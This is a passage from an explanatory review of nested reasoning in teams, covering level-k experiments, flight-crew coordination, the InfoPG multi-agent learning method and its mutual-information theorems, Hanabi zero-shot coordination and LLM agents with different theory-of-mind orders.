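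The bonus now goes to a player whose box is immediately to the left of the other player's. A level-1 player should pick 11, which is just left of 20, and it takes nine steps of reasoning to reach 19. Yet people mostly pick 19 or 20, as 47 of the 72 participants in Virginia did.

The coders found no message from these players that could contain more than two steps of reasoning, so the players were not reasoning nine steps ahead. Of the 47, 34 mentioned wanting a safe payoff. Among the level-0 participants, 39 per cent suggested 20 and 26 per cent suggested 19. Other players overestimated how many would suggest 20, putting 70 per cent of the weight on it when they described what they expected from non-strategic players.

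Wang and colleagues calculate that 19 is the best response to what the level-0 participants actually suggested. The same choice can therefore indicate nine steps of reasoning or only one, depending on where the researcher assumes reasoning starts. This may help explain why people's measured levels vary so much from game to game. Participants' choices in the guessing contest and the box game were uncorrelated, but the levels coders read from their messages correlated at about 0.26. This correlation is weak and, with so few participants, could be due to chance.

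### Whose argument prevails

The same messages can show how teammates influence each other. Penczynski compared each player's level in the original guessing contest with her partner's, using the fewest steps that each message clearly contained. He then looked at whether she moved towards her partner's number after the exchange:

| Partner's message, compared with the player's own | Moved towards partner's number | Did not change | Moved away |
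|---|---|---|---|
| More steps of reasoning | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| The same number of steps | 21 | 13 | 0 |
| Fewer steps | 11 | 13 | 1 |

Players who moved towards a partner with a simpler argument usually moved only a little. They may have learned something useful about their opponents. In the example above, the player who began with 23 had just seen a real person suggest 77, and so had reason to expect a higher average from the other teams.

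Talking lowered the average choice from 43.9 to 39.7, but a lower number is not always better in this contest. Of the 55 people who changed their minds, 33 ended up closer to the winning number and 22 further from it.

The better argument doesn't have to involve nested reasoning. Penczynski also had 138 students answer questions about the dates of historical events, such as the birth of Copernicus. Partners were more persuasive when they offered more relevant facts or gave a narrower range of dates.

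Arad, Grubiak and Penczynski (2022), in *Does communicating within a team influence individuals' reasoning and decisions?*, tested whether being in a team makes people think harder before they hear from anyone. They assigned 750 students to four conditions. Some decided alone, some had a teammate but could not communicate, some exchanged suggestions, and some exchanged suggestions and written reasons.

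One task was to guess the colours of five cards drawn from a pack with 36 green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown cards. Guessing green every time gives 1.8 correct answers on average. Many people imitate the mix of colours in the pack, but someone who guesses two greens and one of each other colour averages 1.36. The other tasks were a contest in which players divide 120 troops among six battlefields, and an auction in which each bidder has only partial information about an object's value.

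Having a teammate, suggesting a choice and writing down reasons had no systematic effect on people's first choices. Their choices improved after they heard from a partner, especially if the partner explained the suggestion. In the card task, seeing a partner's suggestion made a significant difference only when it came with reasons. Across the three tasks, when the partner had the more sophisticated suggestion, adding reasons made a player an estimated 17 to 27 percentage points more likely to improve her own choice.

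This finding is evidence that communication helps, but it does not show that more rounds are better, since each pair had only one exchange. It also does not show that reasoning about a teammate's reasoning plays a special role. A player who reads "green is the most common colour, so always pick green" can check the argument without considering what her partner thinks of her.

### Whether teams reason more deeply than individuals

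If teammates adopt the better of two arguments, teams will choose more like their better members than like the average person. Researchers often compare teams with a demanding benchmark called "truth wins", which assumes that a team solves a problem whenever at least one member could solve it alone. If 40 per cent of individuals can solve a problem, 64 per cent of randomly formed pairs should solve it (1 − 0.6²). A higher success rate would mean some pairs solve problems that neither member could solve alone.

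In 2005, David Cooper and John Kagel found that pairs who could chat played more strategically than individuals. In their games, an established firm makes a choice that a potential competitor sees and uses to judge whether entering the market would be profitable, so the established firm does better if it considers what its choice will reveal. In the harder games, the pairs beat the truth-wins benchmark, which assumes that a pair succeeds whenever either member would have succeeded alone. When the payoffs changed, the pairs applied what they had learned, while individuals played less strategically than people who were new to the game.

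Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter reached a more limited conclusion in the same year. They compared individuals with groups of three in repeated guessing contests. The groups' choices varied less and moved towards the equilibrium faster, though the groups did not reason better at the start. Groups also earned more than individuals when the two competed. The faster convergence resembles Nagel's finding that people's guesses can fall from round to round without anyone reasoning through more steps.

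Teams often make more sophisticated choices than individuals, but most of this evidence is consistent with one member reasoning further and telling the other. Cooper and Kagel's result goes beyond that, because some of their pairs seem to have worked out together what neither member would have worked out alone. Even then, the pairs were reasoning about their opponents, and each member could read what their partner thought.

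### Two groups trying to coordinate

Deeper reasoning about outsiders can help a team win a contest. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) studied what happens when two groups need to make the same choice. In Mannheim and Heidelberg, 142 students played eight games in groups of two. Members of a group could write to each other, but not to the other group. Each student suggested choices and wrote messages for all eight games before reading anything from their partner.

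In four of the games, each group chose X or Y, and neither earned anything unless both chose the same letter. The table shows the chance that two members, one drawn at random from each group, would suggest the same letter. It also shows in how many messages members proposed using the labels to coordinate, as a team reasoner would, and the average level that van Elten and Penczynski estimated from choices and messages.

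| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Chance of matching | Messages using labels to coordinate | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 93% | 45% | 0.49 |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 49% | 5% | 1.28 |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 49% | 5% | 1.41 |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 50% | 4% | 1.16 |

When both letters paid the same, nearly everyone suggested X, often because it comes first. A payoff difference of 0.1, worth four euro cents, reduced their success to about chance level. People began asking which letter the other group would prefer, instead of looking for one that both groups would notice.

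One player wrote that a group could afford to give way over four cents, but that the other group would think so too, so the player's group should choose the letter that paid it more. If both groups reasoned this way, they would choose different letters, as in the Battle of the Sexes.

Higher levels of reasoning thus went with worse coordination, but may not have caused it. The unequal payoffs led the groups to prefer different options, which could have made coordination harder however people reasoned. The measure also makes this pattern more likely, because a message such as "choose X, it comes first" contains no chain of beliefs. The coders would usually place it at a low level even if its writer had thought carefully about how to coordinate.

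Looking for a common rule was not always enough to coordinate either. In another game, the groups had to choose the same slice of a pie. All three slices paid the same, but one had a different colour and position. About 64 per cent of messages proposed using labels or appearance to coordinate, yet the chance of matching was only 44 per cent. Many people chose the odd slice, but many others chose a slice marked with a dollar sign.

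The messages may also leave out part of people's reasoning. A quarter of the possible messages were empty, and a writer may mention only the argument she thinks will persuade her partner. Van Elten and Penczynski think large omissions are unlikely, because people wrote down longer chains of reasoning when the payoffs differed, but they accept that they cannot rule omissions out.

### Crews that anticipate each other

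By the 1970s, better engines and instruments had made mechanical failures so rare that most airline accidents involved problems with the crew. Airlines had long valued strong, independent pilots, and now needed those pilots to work well together. Researchers began studying how flight crews, and later medical and military teams, coordinate when they have little time to talk.

Much of this research uses the idea of a shared mental model, which means that team members understand the task, the equipment and each person's role in similar ways. This can allow implicit coordination, in which people adjust to each other without discussing it first. For example, a nurse who knows the next stage of an operation can hand the surgeon a clamp before being asked.

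Researchers can look for implicit coordination by comparing how much information people pass on with how much they request:

anticipation ratio = number of pieces of information passed on / number of requests for information

A crew that passes on 60 pieces of information has a ratio of 3 if it makes 20 requests and 1 if it makes 60. A high ratio suggests that members know what their colleagues need. But it could also mean that they pass on useless information or are afraid to ask questions, so the ratio is hard to interpret unless the researcher also measures how well the team performs.

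Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty used such measures in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), a simulator experiment with naval command teams. They trained teams to recognise signs of stress and to switch from explicit to implicit coordination when the workload rose. The trained teams performed better than before and better than untrained teams, and their communication changed in ways that suggested more anticipation.

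This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of good and bad crews, because the researchers changed how some teams worked. But the training taught several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from anticipating colleagues' needs. The result also complicates the claim that good teams rely on repeated communication, because the training was meant to prepare teams so that they needed less discussion under pressure.

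Meta-analyses find that communication is positively correlated with team performance. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch (2009) combined 72 studies of information sharing in 4,795 groups. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance, so differences in information sharing accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing information that not everyone already had, and 0.32 for how openly the team talked.

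A larger meta-analysis of 150 studies by Shannon Marlow and colleagues (2018) also found that communication quality was more closely related to performance than communication frequency was. These are correlations, and they may partly arise because successful teams find it easier to talk. Still, they suggest that a team should worry more about whether the right information reaches the right person than about how many messages it exchanges.

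None of these measures captures nested reasoning. Researchers typically assess a shared mental model by asking team members separately how parts of the task are related, then checking how similar their answers are. Two pilots who took the same course may give identical answers without having thought about each other.

Anticipating a colleague's needs requires at most first-order theory of mind, which means predicting what another person will think or do. A nurse who has a clamp ready before the surgeon asks has to predict that the surgeon will need it. She does not have to work out what the surgeon expects her to do, which would take second-order theory of mind. She might not even need to think about the surgeon's mind, because she may have learned that a clamp always comes next.

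Working teams also use closed-loop communication to avoid guessing what others have understood. One person gives an instruction, a second repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is correct. The main purpose is to catch mistakes, although the exchange looks like several rounds of messages.

To test nested reasoning directly, researchers could ask each crew member what a colleague will do next and what that colleague expects the crew member to do. They could then check whether accuracy on the second question predicts performance after controlling for accuracy on the first. Without such a test, a finding that good teams communicate well cannot show that nested reasoning improved their performance.

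### The sources behind the claim

Konan and colleagues cite four works when they introduce their claim about human teams:

| Work cited | What they cite it for | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Salas and colleagues (1992) | Sharing information builds team cognition | Team performance and training |
| Frith and Frith (2005) | Good teams benefit from theory of mind | Theory of mind in general |
| Goodie and colleagues (2012) | Good teams benefit from nested reasoning about members' actions | Nested reasoning in competitive games |
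| Tokadlı and Dorneich (2019) | Nested reasoning and communication together help human teams cooperate | Moving from human teams to teams with autonomous systems |

*Toward an understanding of team performance and training*, by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, is relevant to the first half of the claim. It is part of the research on working teams described above, which gives good reasons to think that sharing information matters. But that research does not show that teams need several rounds of messages, and it does not measure levels of reasoning about teammates.

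Chris and Uta Frith's two-page introduction to theory of mind can support the general point that people reason about other minds. But the claim is about what distinguishes good teams from others, and almost every adult has some theory of mind, including the members of bad teams.

Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young studied nested reasoning directly in *Levels of theory-of-mind reasoning in competitive games*. They found that people could reason through more levels than earlier experiments had suggested. In a University of Georgia statement, Goodie said that people do so "fairly easily and automatically" if the game is simple and makes them pay attention to competition.

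This is evidence that people can reason several levels deep, but the players were opponents. A player gains by reasoning one step further than her opponent. Teammates with a common interest have no reason to outguess each other, and can simply tell each other what they plan to do. If competition helped bring out the deeper reasoning, the result may be a poor guide to how the same people would think in a team.

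People also don't always reason this way when they compete. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* examined matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Many children and adults seemed to use theory of mind, but the analysis also often matched participants to a simpler strategy of reacting to the previous round.

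The fourth citation matters most, because Konan and colleagues use it to support the combination of communication and nested reasoning. The cited conference paper, *Interaction paradigms: from human-human teaming to human-autonomy teaming* by Güliz Tokadlı and Michael Dorneich, is about how ways of working in human teams might carry over to teams that include autonomous systems. That is useful background for designing a software teammate, but the claim needs evidence that human teams do better when their members reason about each other at more levels, and a paper on this subject is unlikely to provide it.

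## Learning agents that exchange intentions in rounds

Konan and colleagues turned their claim about human teams into InfoPG, a method for training software agents. Before any agent acts, each one sends its tentative choice of action to its neighbours, receives theirs, and reconsiders its own. The agents repeat this k times. With software, researchers can vary k directly and see whether the team does better.

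The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, here a neural network, gives the probability of each action for each observation. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent had come to expect, and less likely if it turned out worse. Learning is harder with several agents because the others' behaviour changes as they learn too.

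InfoPG has no central controller. Each agent sees only part of the situation, receives its own reward and trains its own networks. The aim is a high average reward for the whole team.

### From first guess to action

At every time step, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent makes a first guess at its action from its own observation.
2. It sends the guess to its neighbours, which are the agents within communication range, and receives theirs.
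3. A second network combines the agent's own guess with its neighbours' guesses to produce a new guess.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have done them k times.
5. They all carry out their latest guesses, and each receives its own reward.
6. During training, each agent uses its reward to adjust both of its networks.

Suppose that agent i has one neighbour, j. Let oᵢ be what agent i observes and aᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ its guess after r rounds. The first network is π_enc and the second is π_com. The probability of agent i's whole series of guesses is then:

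π_enc(aᵢ⁽⁰⁾ | oᵢ) × π_com(aᵢ⁽¹⁾ | aᵢ⁽⁰⁾, aⱼ⁽⁰⁾) × … × π_com(aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ | aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, aⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

There are two versions. Basic InfoPG learns only from results that were better than expected and ignores the rest. Advantage InfoPG learns from both.

### Results in four tasks

Konan and colleagues tested the method on four video-game tasks. In cooperative Pong, two paddles keep a ball in play. In Pistonball, five pistons in a row move a ball left by rising and falling under it. In Multiwalker, two robots carry a package on their heads. In the StarCraft task, three marines fight three enemies.

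The table shows the average team reward over 100 test trials.

| Method | Pong | Pistonball | Multiwalker | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic InfoPG | 0.13 | 7.47 | 3.56 | 4.40 |
| Advantage InfoPG | 0.25 | 7.33 | 11.81 | 3.73 |
| Agents that learn to predict their neighbours' actions (MOA) | −0.30 | 4.10 | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Agents that communicate without levels | 0.13 | 1.06 | −1.7 | 0.24 |
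| Agents that model others without talking (PR2) | −0.84 | 1.90 | −84 | 0.64 |
| Agents that do neither | 0.04 | 0.89 | −66 | 0.00 |

In Pistonball, teams using basic InfoPG finished in about 17 steps on average, compared with 136 for agents that communicated without levels. In Pong, the two methods earned the same reward, though InfoPG kept the ball in play longer.

The comparison favours InfoPG in that Konan and colleagues report its results for whichever number of rounds (k) did best in each task. The number matters a good deal in Multiwalker. With one round, the robots did the splits to keep the package steady and earned about 0, no more than the agents that predicted their neighbours. With two rounds they also shuffled forward, and with three they walked, earning up to 10. Further rounds helped in Pistonball too, but made no significant difference in Pong.

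The standard errors are small, but they come from repeated tests of trained policies, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained from scratch.

### A faulty teammate

In another Pistonball experiment, the middle piston moved at random throughout training. Konan and colleagues present this as a version of the Byzantine generals problem, in which a group must agree on a plan although some members may send false messages. The faulty piston badly hurt the performance of basic InfoPG and of the agents that predicted their neighbours, while Advantage InfoPG did best.

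In one episode, the fourth piston from the left hardly changed its plan after hearing from the faulty one. After it exchanged guesses with the fifth piston, both became much more likely to move up, and together they threw the ball over the faulty piston.

This shows that agents can learn to ignore useless messages. It is a mild test of resistance to deception, because the faulty piston was not trying to mislead the others, who had all of training to learn that it was unreliable. It would be much harder to deal with a teammate that stayed honest until its lies would do the most damage.

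### Are the rounds levels of reasoning?

Konan and colleagues describe each round in InfoPG as one more level of reasoning about teammates. But InfoPG agents tell their neighbours what they are planning, and Konan and colleagues themselves say that direct communication removes the need to model other agents.

The rounds also differ from the steps of the level-k model. In InfoPG, training changes the first guess, so it need not be as naive as a level-0 choice. Only the final action earns a reward, so an intermediate guess need not be a best response to earlier ones and may be useful as a message even if it would be a poor action.

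These messages can also contain more than an intention. A piston can only move up, move down or stay still, but the agents exchange lists of 20 numbers in Pistonball and up to 50 in the other tasks. Such a list could include the ball's position. Each piston receives messages only from the pistons next to it, so with three rounds, information can reach it from three pistons away. More rounds might therefore help simply by spreading information further along the row.

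That explanation does not work for Multiwalker, which has only two robots. But each extra round also gives a robot's network another step of computation before the robot acts. Researchers could separate the effect of communication from the effect of longer computation by running the second network three times while sending messages only once.

The contrast is clearest in StarCraft, where agents with k = 0 ran away from the enemy, while agents with k = 1 advanced in a triangle and used one marine as bait while the other two fired. Konan and colleagues see this as the difference between naive and strategic players. But the k = 1 agents also exchanged one round of messages and the k = 0 agents exchanged none, which is enough to explain the difference in behavior.

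Learning agents can also exchange intentions without several rounds of communication. In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022), two agents took turns announcing a preferred action, and the other agent responded. Cooperative agents settled on a joint policy faster than agents that could not communicate, but self-interested agents sometimes kept cycling between policies.

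Cycling can be better than settling on one option in these games, because each outcome has a separate score for each goal. In one of their examples, two agents must choose the same option. One option scores 10 on the first goal and 2 on the second, and the other option reverses the scores. If an agent's satisfaction is the product of its average scores, always choosing one option gives 20. Cycling between the two options gives an average of 6 on each goal, so satisfaction rises to 36.

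### The theorems about mutual information

Konan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that InfoPG increases the mutual information between teammates' actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, called its entropy, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose Ana goes to each of two cafés half the time. If she always goes where Ben goes, knowing his choice removes all uncertainty about hers, and the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. If she ignores him, it is 0. It is also 0 if both always go to Peet's, because there is no uncertainty to remove. A team can therefore be perfectly coordinated even when the mutual information between its members' choices is 0.

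The first of three theorems links an agent's final guess to its neighbour's final guess, so that the other two can be about the actions the agents actually take. The second gives a lower bound. If π is the probability of the agent's most likely action, given its neighbour's action, then:

π log π ≤ I

This inequality is true but uninformative, because it holds for every policy, including one that ignores the neighbour completely. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm, and therefore π log π, is never positive, while mutual information is never negative. Konan and colleagues argue that training raises the bound and therefore the mutual information, but raising a lower bound from −0.3 to −0.1 does not force up a quantity that is already at least zero.

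The argument also assumes that an agent is equally likely to take each action, averaged over everything its neighbour might do. This excludes a piston that always moves up. Because H(X) is then fixed at its highest value, the mutual information must rise if an agent becomes more certain of its action once it knows its neighbour's. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, because an agent whose actions are varied overall but predictable from its neighbour's must be coordinating with that neighbour.

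Konan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the second network has no basis for a choice without the neighbour's action as input. But that network also receives the agent's own previous guess, and training can bias it toward one action whatever its inputs, because nothing in the method keeps the actions evenly balanced.

One step of the proof also fails for an agent that chooses among three actions with equal probability, because the step requires −1.10 to be at least −0.37. The stated bound still holds for such an agent, but only because mutual information cannot be negative.

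The third theorem gives an upper bound, where |A| is the number of actions:

I ≤ 2 log |A| + 2 log π

The bound is meant to explain why advantage InfoPG copes with a faulty teammate. After a bad result, training lowers π, which lowers the bound. With three actions, however, mutual information cannot exceed log 3, or 1.10, and the bound is higher than that whenever π is above 58 per cent. An agent can therefore become much less certain without the bound limiting mutual information.

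The paper's graphs show estimated mutual information rising as the agents improve. The estimate is the average of the lower and upper bounds, so it depends only on π and the number of actions. The table gives the estimate for three ways a piston could behave.

| Behaviour | π | True mutual information | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1/3 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Always moves up | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
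| Copies a neighbour that moves at random | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The estimate does not distinguish a piston that follows its neighbour from one that ignores it. The rising curves show that the agents became more certain of their actions, as learning agents usually do. The game scores do not depend on the theorems, so InfoPG may still be a good method, but its success is not evidence for this explanation.

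### Levels without messages

Other researchers gave agents levels of reasoning without letting them communicate. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced PR2, in which each agent estimates how the other would respond to each action it might take. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (2019) extended this to any number of levels, starting from agents that do not think strategically. These methods are closer to level-k reasoning than InfoPG is, because each agent has to predict what the other will do.

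PR2 did poorly in Konan and colleagues' tests, but those tests do not show that messages are better than reasoning in general. A piston that sees only the space around it lacks information its neighbours have, which a message can supply.

The card game Hanabi is a better test of reasoning about a partner, because its rules strictly limit communication. The deck has cards numbered 1 to 5 in five colours. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and together they try to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or use a token to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The best score is 25, and the game ends after three wrong plays, usually with a score of 0.

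The rules require hints to be true, but players can infer more from them than their literal meaning. If Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is green, he may wonder why she chose that hint and conclude that he should play the card.

### The problem with strangers

Agents that train together can learn to play Hanabi almost perfectly and still play badly with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes agents that averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same training method, because the agents in each run had invented their own code. For example, one agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

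That paper's remedy, Other-Play, prevents agents from giving special meanings to particular colours, for example by shuffling the colours that one player sees during training. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the ordinary one, keeping the points they had already scored if a game ended early.

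InfoPG's agents may have the same weakness. People who join a new team at least share a language with their colleagues, but these agents learn what their lists of numbers mean by training together, so an agent from another team would probably not understand the lists.

Early attempts to avoid private codes by using levels of reasoning failed, though the approach seems promising because each level builds predictably on the one below. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports k-level training up to level 10. Agents from different runs scored best together at level 9, averaging 6.87 points, and fell to 2.05 at level 10.

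Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made the approach work by changing the order of training. They started with a level-0 player that chose legal moves at random, then trained five higher levels, each to play as well as possible with the level below. When they trained the levels one at a time, the level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20 per cent of games with the agents from other runs, compared with 0.4 per cent with its own partner.

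Training all the levels at the same time raised the score with unfamiliar level-4 agents to 23.16. Each agent trained with a partner that kept changing, so it could not rely on that partner's quirks. Since the number of levels stayed the same, the improvement came from more varied practice rather than deeper reasoning.

Cui and colleagues did better still by training one more agent to play with the whole range of levels, with about three quarters of its practice against partners from the top two levels. A cognitive hierarchy, in which most practice partners came from low levels, did slightly worse than the simpler k-level method. Low-level partners give less reliable hints, so hints are less worth using.

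### Fixing the meaning of level 0

A level-1 player in the level-k model expects her partner to act at random, both now and later. This assumption is a poor basis for teamwork, because she has no reason to give useful information to someone she expects to ignore it.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives agents different assumptions about a partner's past and future moves. A level-1 agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so it infers nothing from them beyond the facts they reveal, but it expects its partner to play sensibly from now on. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and also expects sensible play in future. Each higher level does the same with the level below it.

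A small game illustrates the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also leave the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

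| Training method | What the agents learn | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | Use the light as a code | 10 or −10, about equally often |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 1 | Leave the game | 1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | Remove the barrier | 5 |

The light is cheap talk and has no agreed meaning. Half of the jointly trained agents take it to mean "cat" and half take it to mean "dog". Removing the barrier carries a large penalty, but every agent understands the result.

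Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given level 0 and a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices, their method has only one solution. Two agents that never met during training should therefore arrive at the same policy if they start from the same level 0. In practice, training is imperfect, and small differences between runs can grow at higher levels.

The proof applies only when players take turns. If two players choose at the same time and score 1 for making the same choice, separate runs could settle on different choices. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the choices in an artificial order, without letting the second player see the first choice. The second player then treats the first player's choice as random. In Hi-Lo, this makes High the better choice for the second player, and the first can predict that and choose High too. But if both options are equally good, the second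 player has no reason to prefer either, so the pair matches only half the time even though both players reason the same way.

The table compares the methods in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives each method's score when paired with an agent trained to imitate people on a board-game website. The first four rows come from Cui and colleagues, and the rest from Hu and colleagues.

| Method | With agents from other runs | With the imitator of people |
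|---|---|---|
| k-level, one level at a time | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| k-level, all levels together | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels together | 21.42 | 14.59 |
| Extra agent trained with all the k-levels | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
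| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Cui and colleagues claimed the best result with the imitator, but their comparison used a score of 16.00 for off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues report 16.76, which would put off-belief learning ahead, so the two methods are best treated as about equal on this test.

An agent that reads nothing into its partner's choices does well, and most of the gain from higher levels comes with the second level. Whether further levels help depends on what the partner's hints mean. With an agent that mostly hints at colours, the score rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4. With one that mostly hints at numbers, it peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4.

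### Newer tests with human-like partners

Those comparisons used different stand-ins for people, and the researchers kept most of these stand-ins private. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) provided a common test in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained stand-ins on more than 100,000 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then let them improve by practising together while staying close to human play. Other researchers can test an agent against the stand-ins online but cannot train with them.

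Level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points with these stand-ins, the best result among the methods tested, although it was trained without human games. An agent trained to play with a model that imitated a small sample of human games came second with 19.41. Other-Play, a leading method in 2020, averaged 13.91, and ordinary joint training 10.16. The stand-ins averaged 22.76 when they played each other. The test did not include Cui and colleagues' agents, so it doesn't show which way of building levels is better.

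*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) offers a way to measure whether higher levels read more into a partner's choices, which scores alone do not show. Each time a player plays a card, the paper calculates how likely the play is to fail, based only on the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The convention gap is the difference between this probability and how often such plays actually fail.

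| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

The level-1 agents play almost as if hints had only their literal meaning, as the theory predicts. Agents at higher levels play cards that look riskier on a literal reading but fail less often, so they must be inferring more than the literal meaning from their partners' choices. By this measure, level 5 is closest to human pairs.

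Fukushima and colleagues prove that, if the deck is properly shuffled and players use only what happens in the game, a gap means that the partner's choices contain information beyond the literal hints. The size of the gap does not show how the player used that information, so we can't conclude from it that people reason through five or more levels. A simple program that plays whichever card its partner has just pointed out had a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that hints at playable cards, which is larger than the level-2 agents' gap. The people in the study played on hanab.live, whose community publishes its conventions, so they could have learned what a hint meant without working out their partner's reasoning.

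## Language-model agents and teams that mix people and AI

InfoPG's agents must learn from scratch what their teammates' messages mean. Language-model agents already share a language with each other and with people, so they can join a team without training with it first. Researchers can also set how deeply these agents reason about a partner and test whether the depth matters.

### Pairing agents with different depths

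Mu, Zeng and colleagues used LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct to build agents with theory of mind of order 0, 1 or 2 (*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, 2026). An order-0 agent responds only to the situation it sees. An order-1 agent predicts what an order-0 partner would do and chooses the action that best fits that prediction. An order-2 agent does the same for an order-1 partner.

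In the simplest task, two agents each choose A or B fifteen times without talking. Each gets 5 points when they choose differently and nothing when they choose the same, so each can score at most 75. In one version each agent sees the partner's last choice, and in another it sees how often the partner has chosen each option. Every game starts just after a round in which both agents chose the same option, because agents that start with different choices by chance tend to keep them.

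Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An order-0 agent sees its partner at A and moves to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to move to B, so it stays at A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay at A, so it moves to B. An order-1 agent therefore succeeds at once with a partner of order 0 or 2. In every other pairing, both agents move or both stay, so they collide again.

Mu and colleagues also used three tasks with a map. In two, the agents have to cross a grid to separate goals without blocking each other, and on the narrower grid one has to step back to let the other pass. In the third, from the video game *Overcooked*, they share a kitchen and have to cook and deliver onion soup. Failed runs counted as taking the maximum time, 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen. The table shows averages over 30 runs, with a range where the result depended on which agent took which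 position.

| Orders of the two agents | Points, last choice visible | Points, counts visible | Steps, wider grid | Steps, narrower grid | Steps, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16–22 | 28–30 | 30 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 49–51 |

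Mu and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate best with partners one order above or below their own. But the logic of the game with A and B suggests that two agents coordinate well whenever one's order is odd and the other's is even. An order-3 agent, for example, would stay at A, so it would fit an order-0 partner as well as an order-2 partner. The experiments stop at order 2, so they can't distinguish between the two rules.

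The results also depend on the kind of task. After a collision, the two agents are in identical positions, so the same reasoning leads both to the same choice, which fails because this game rewards only different choices. In Hi-Lo, the players need to make the same choice, so if order-0 agents go for the larger prize, agents of every order choose High and every pairing succeeds.

Two agents that must choose the same one of two equally good options also succeed with equal orders if both start from the same cue, such as the first option in a list. They can still fail if they have already chosen differently and each reacts to the other's last choice. For example, if two order-0 agents chose A and B, each switches to the other's option and they fail to match again.

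The kitchen has the same problem as the game with A and B, because two cooks cannot stand in the same spot. Mu and colleagues made the problem harder by rearranging the standard layout to be fully symmetric. A rule such as "the first player goes first" would break ties between the cooks without any theory of mind.

### Estimating a partner's order

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent with three models of its partner, one for each order. In each round, the agent follows one model's prediction and then checks all three models against what the partner did. The researchers tried two rules for choosing which model to follow.

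Under the first rule, called Hedge, each model starts with a weight of 1. Each wrong prediction multiplies that model's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The agent then picks a model with probability equal to its share of the total weight. The table applies the rule to an order-1 partner for as long as the two keep colliding. Each time, the models for orders 0 and 2 wrongly predict that the partner will move.

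| Round | Weight of order 0 | Weight of order 1 | Weight of order 2 | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 91% |

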